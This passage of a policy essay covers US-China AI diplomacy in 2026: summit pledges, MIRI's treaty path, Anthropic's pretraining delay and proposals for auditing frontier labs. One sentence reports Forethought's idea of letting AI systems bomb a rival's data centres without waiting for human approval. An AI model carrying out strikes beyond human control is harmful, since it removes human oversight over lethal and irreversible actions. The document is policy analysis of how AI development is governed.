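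Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety talks, as *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News) reported. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved at the Shenzhen summit in November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

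The day after the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. The agreement would be very hard to check, since a foreign government cannot see who approved a strike. It would also appear to rule out one of Forethought's suggestions for making Plan A's threat believable, which is to let AI systems bomb a cheater's data centres without waiting for human approval.

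These are statements of intent. They do not limit training or chips, or require either side to allow inspections. They could still lead to verified limits. MIRI's suggested path to a treaty begins with a joint promise not to use AI for attacks such as those on critical infrastructure, while each country tracks its own chips. The two governments then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs before they start, and verified limits come later. The September channel resembles one of these early steps. Notice of training runs would be the first step that a rival could partly check, and Daley's case for reciprocal warning suggests that both countries might want it even without a limit. Plan A gives something like its own proposal only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

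### What developers have offered

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, noted that neither company had begun a formal pause.

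That September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), called for developers to improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* followed in November with principles for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had taken. The most concrete step was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and protection for the model's weights. Amodei called the delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

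Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks it does not go far enough. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate. If China still raced, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

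Anthropic's delay is an action, which makes it better evidence than a promise. But the company can end it at any time, and China has no right to check it. Some of Amodei's proposed laws would produce stronger evidence. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his proposals as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with much the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. An evaluator inside a company could see whether a forbidden training run had started.

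AI Frontiers likewise proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies without waiting for new monitoring hardware. That would expose far more commercial and military secrets than a filtered device would. Kokotajlo now favours starting with American rules and then inviting China to match them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic limits would slow Chinese companies too, since much of their progress builds on American models. An American law would not bind China, but Chinese officials could examine its auditors' reports before deciding whether to accept similar limits.
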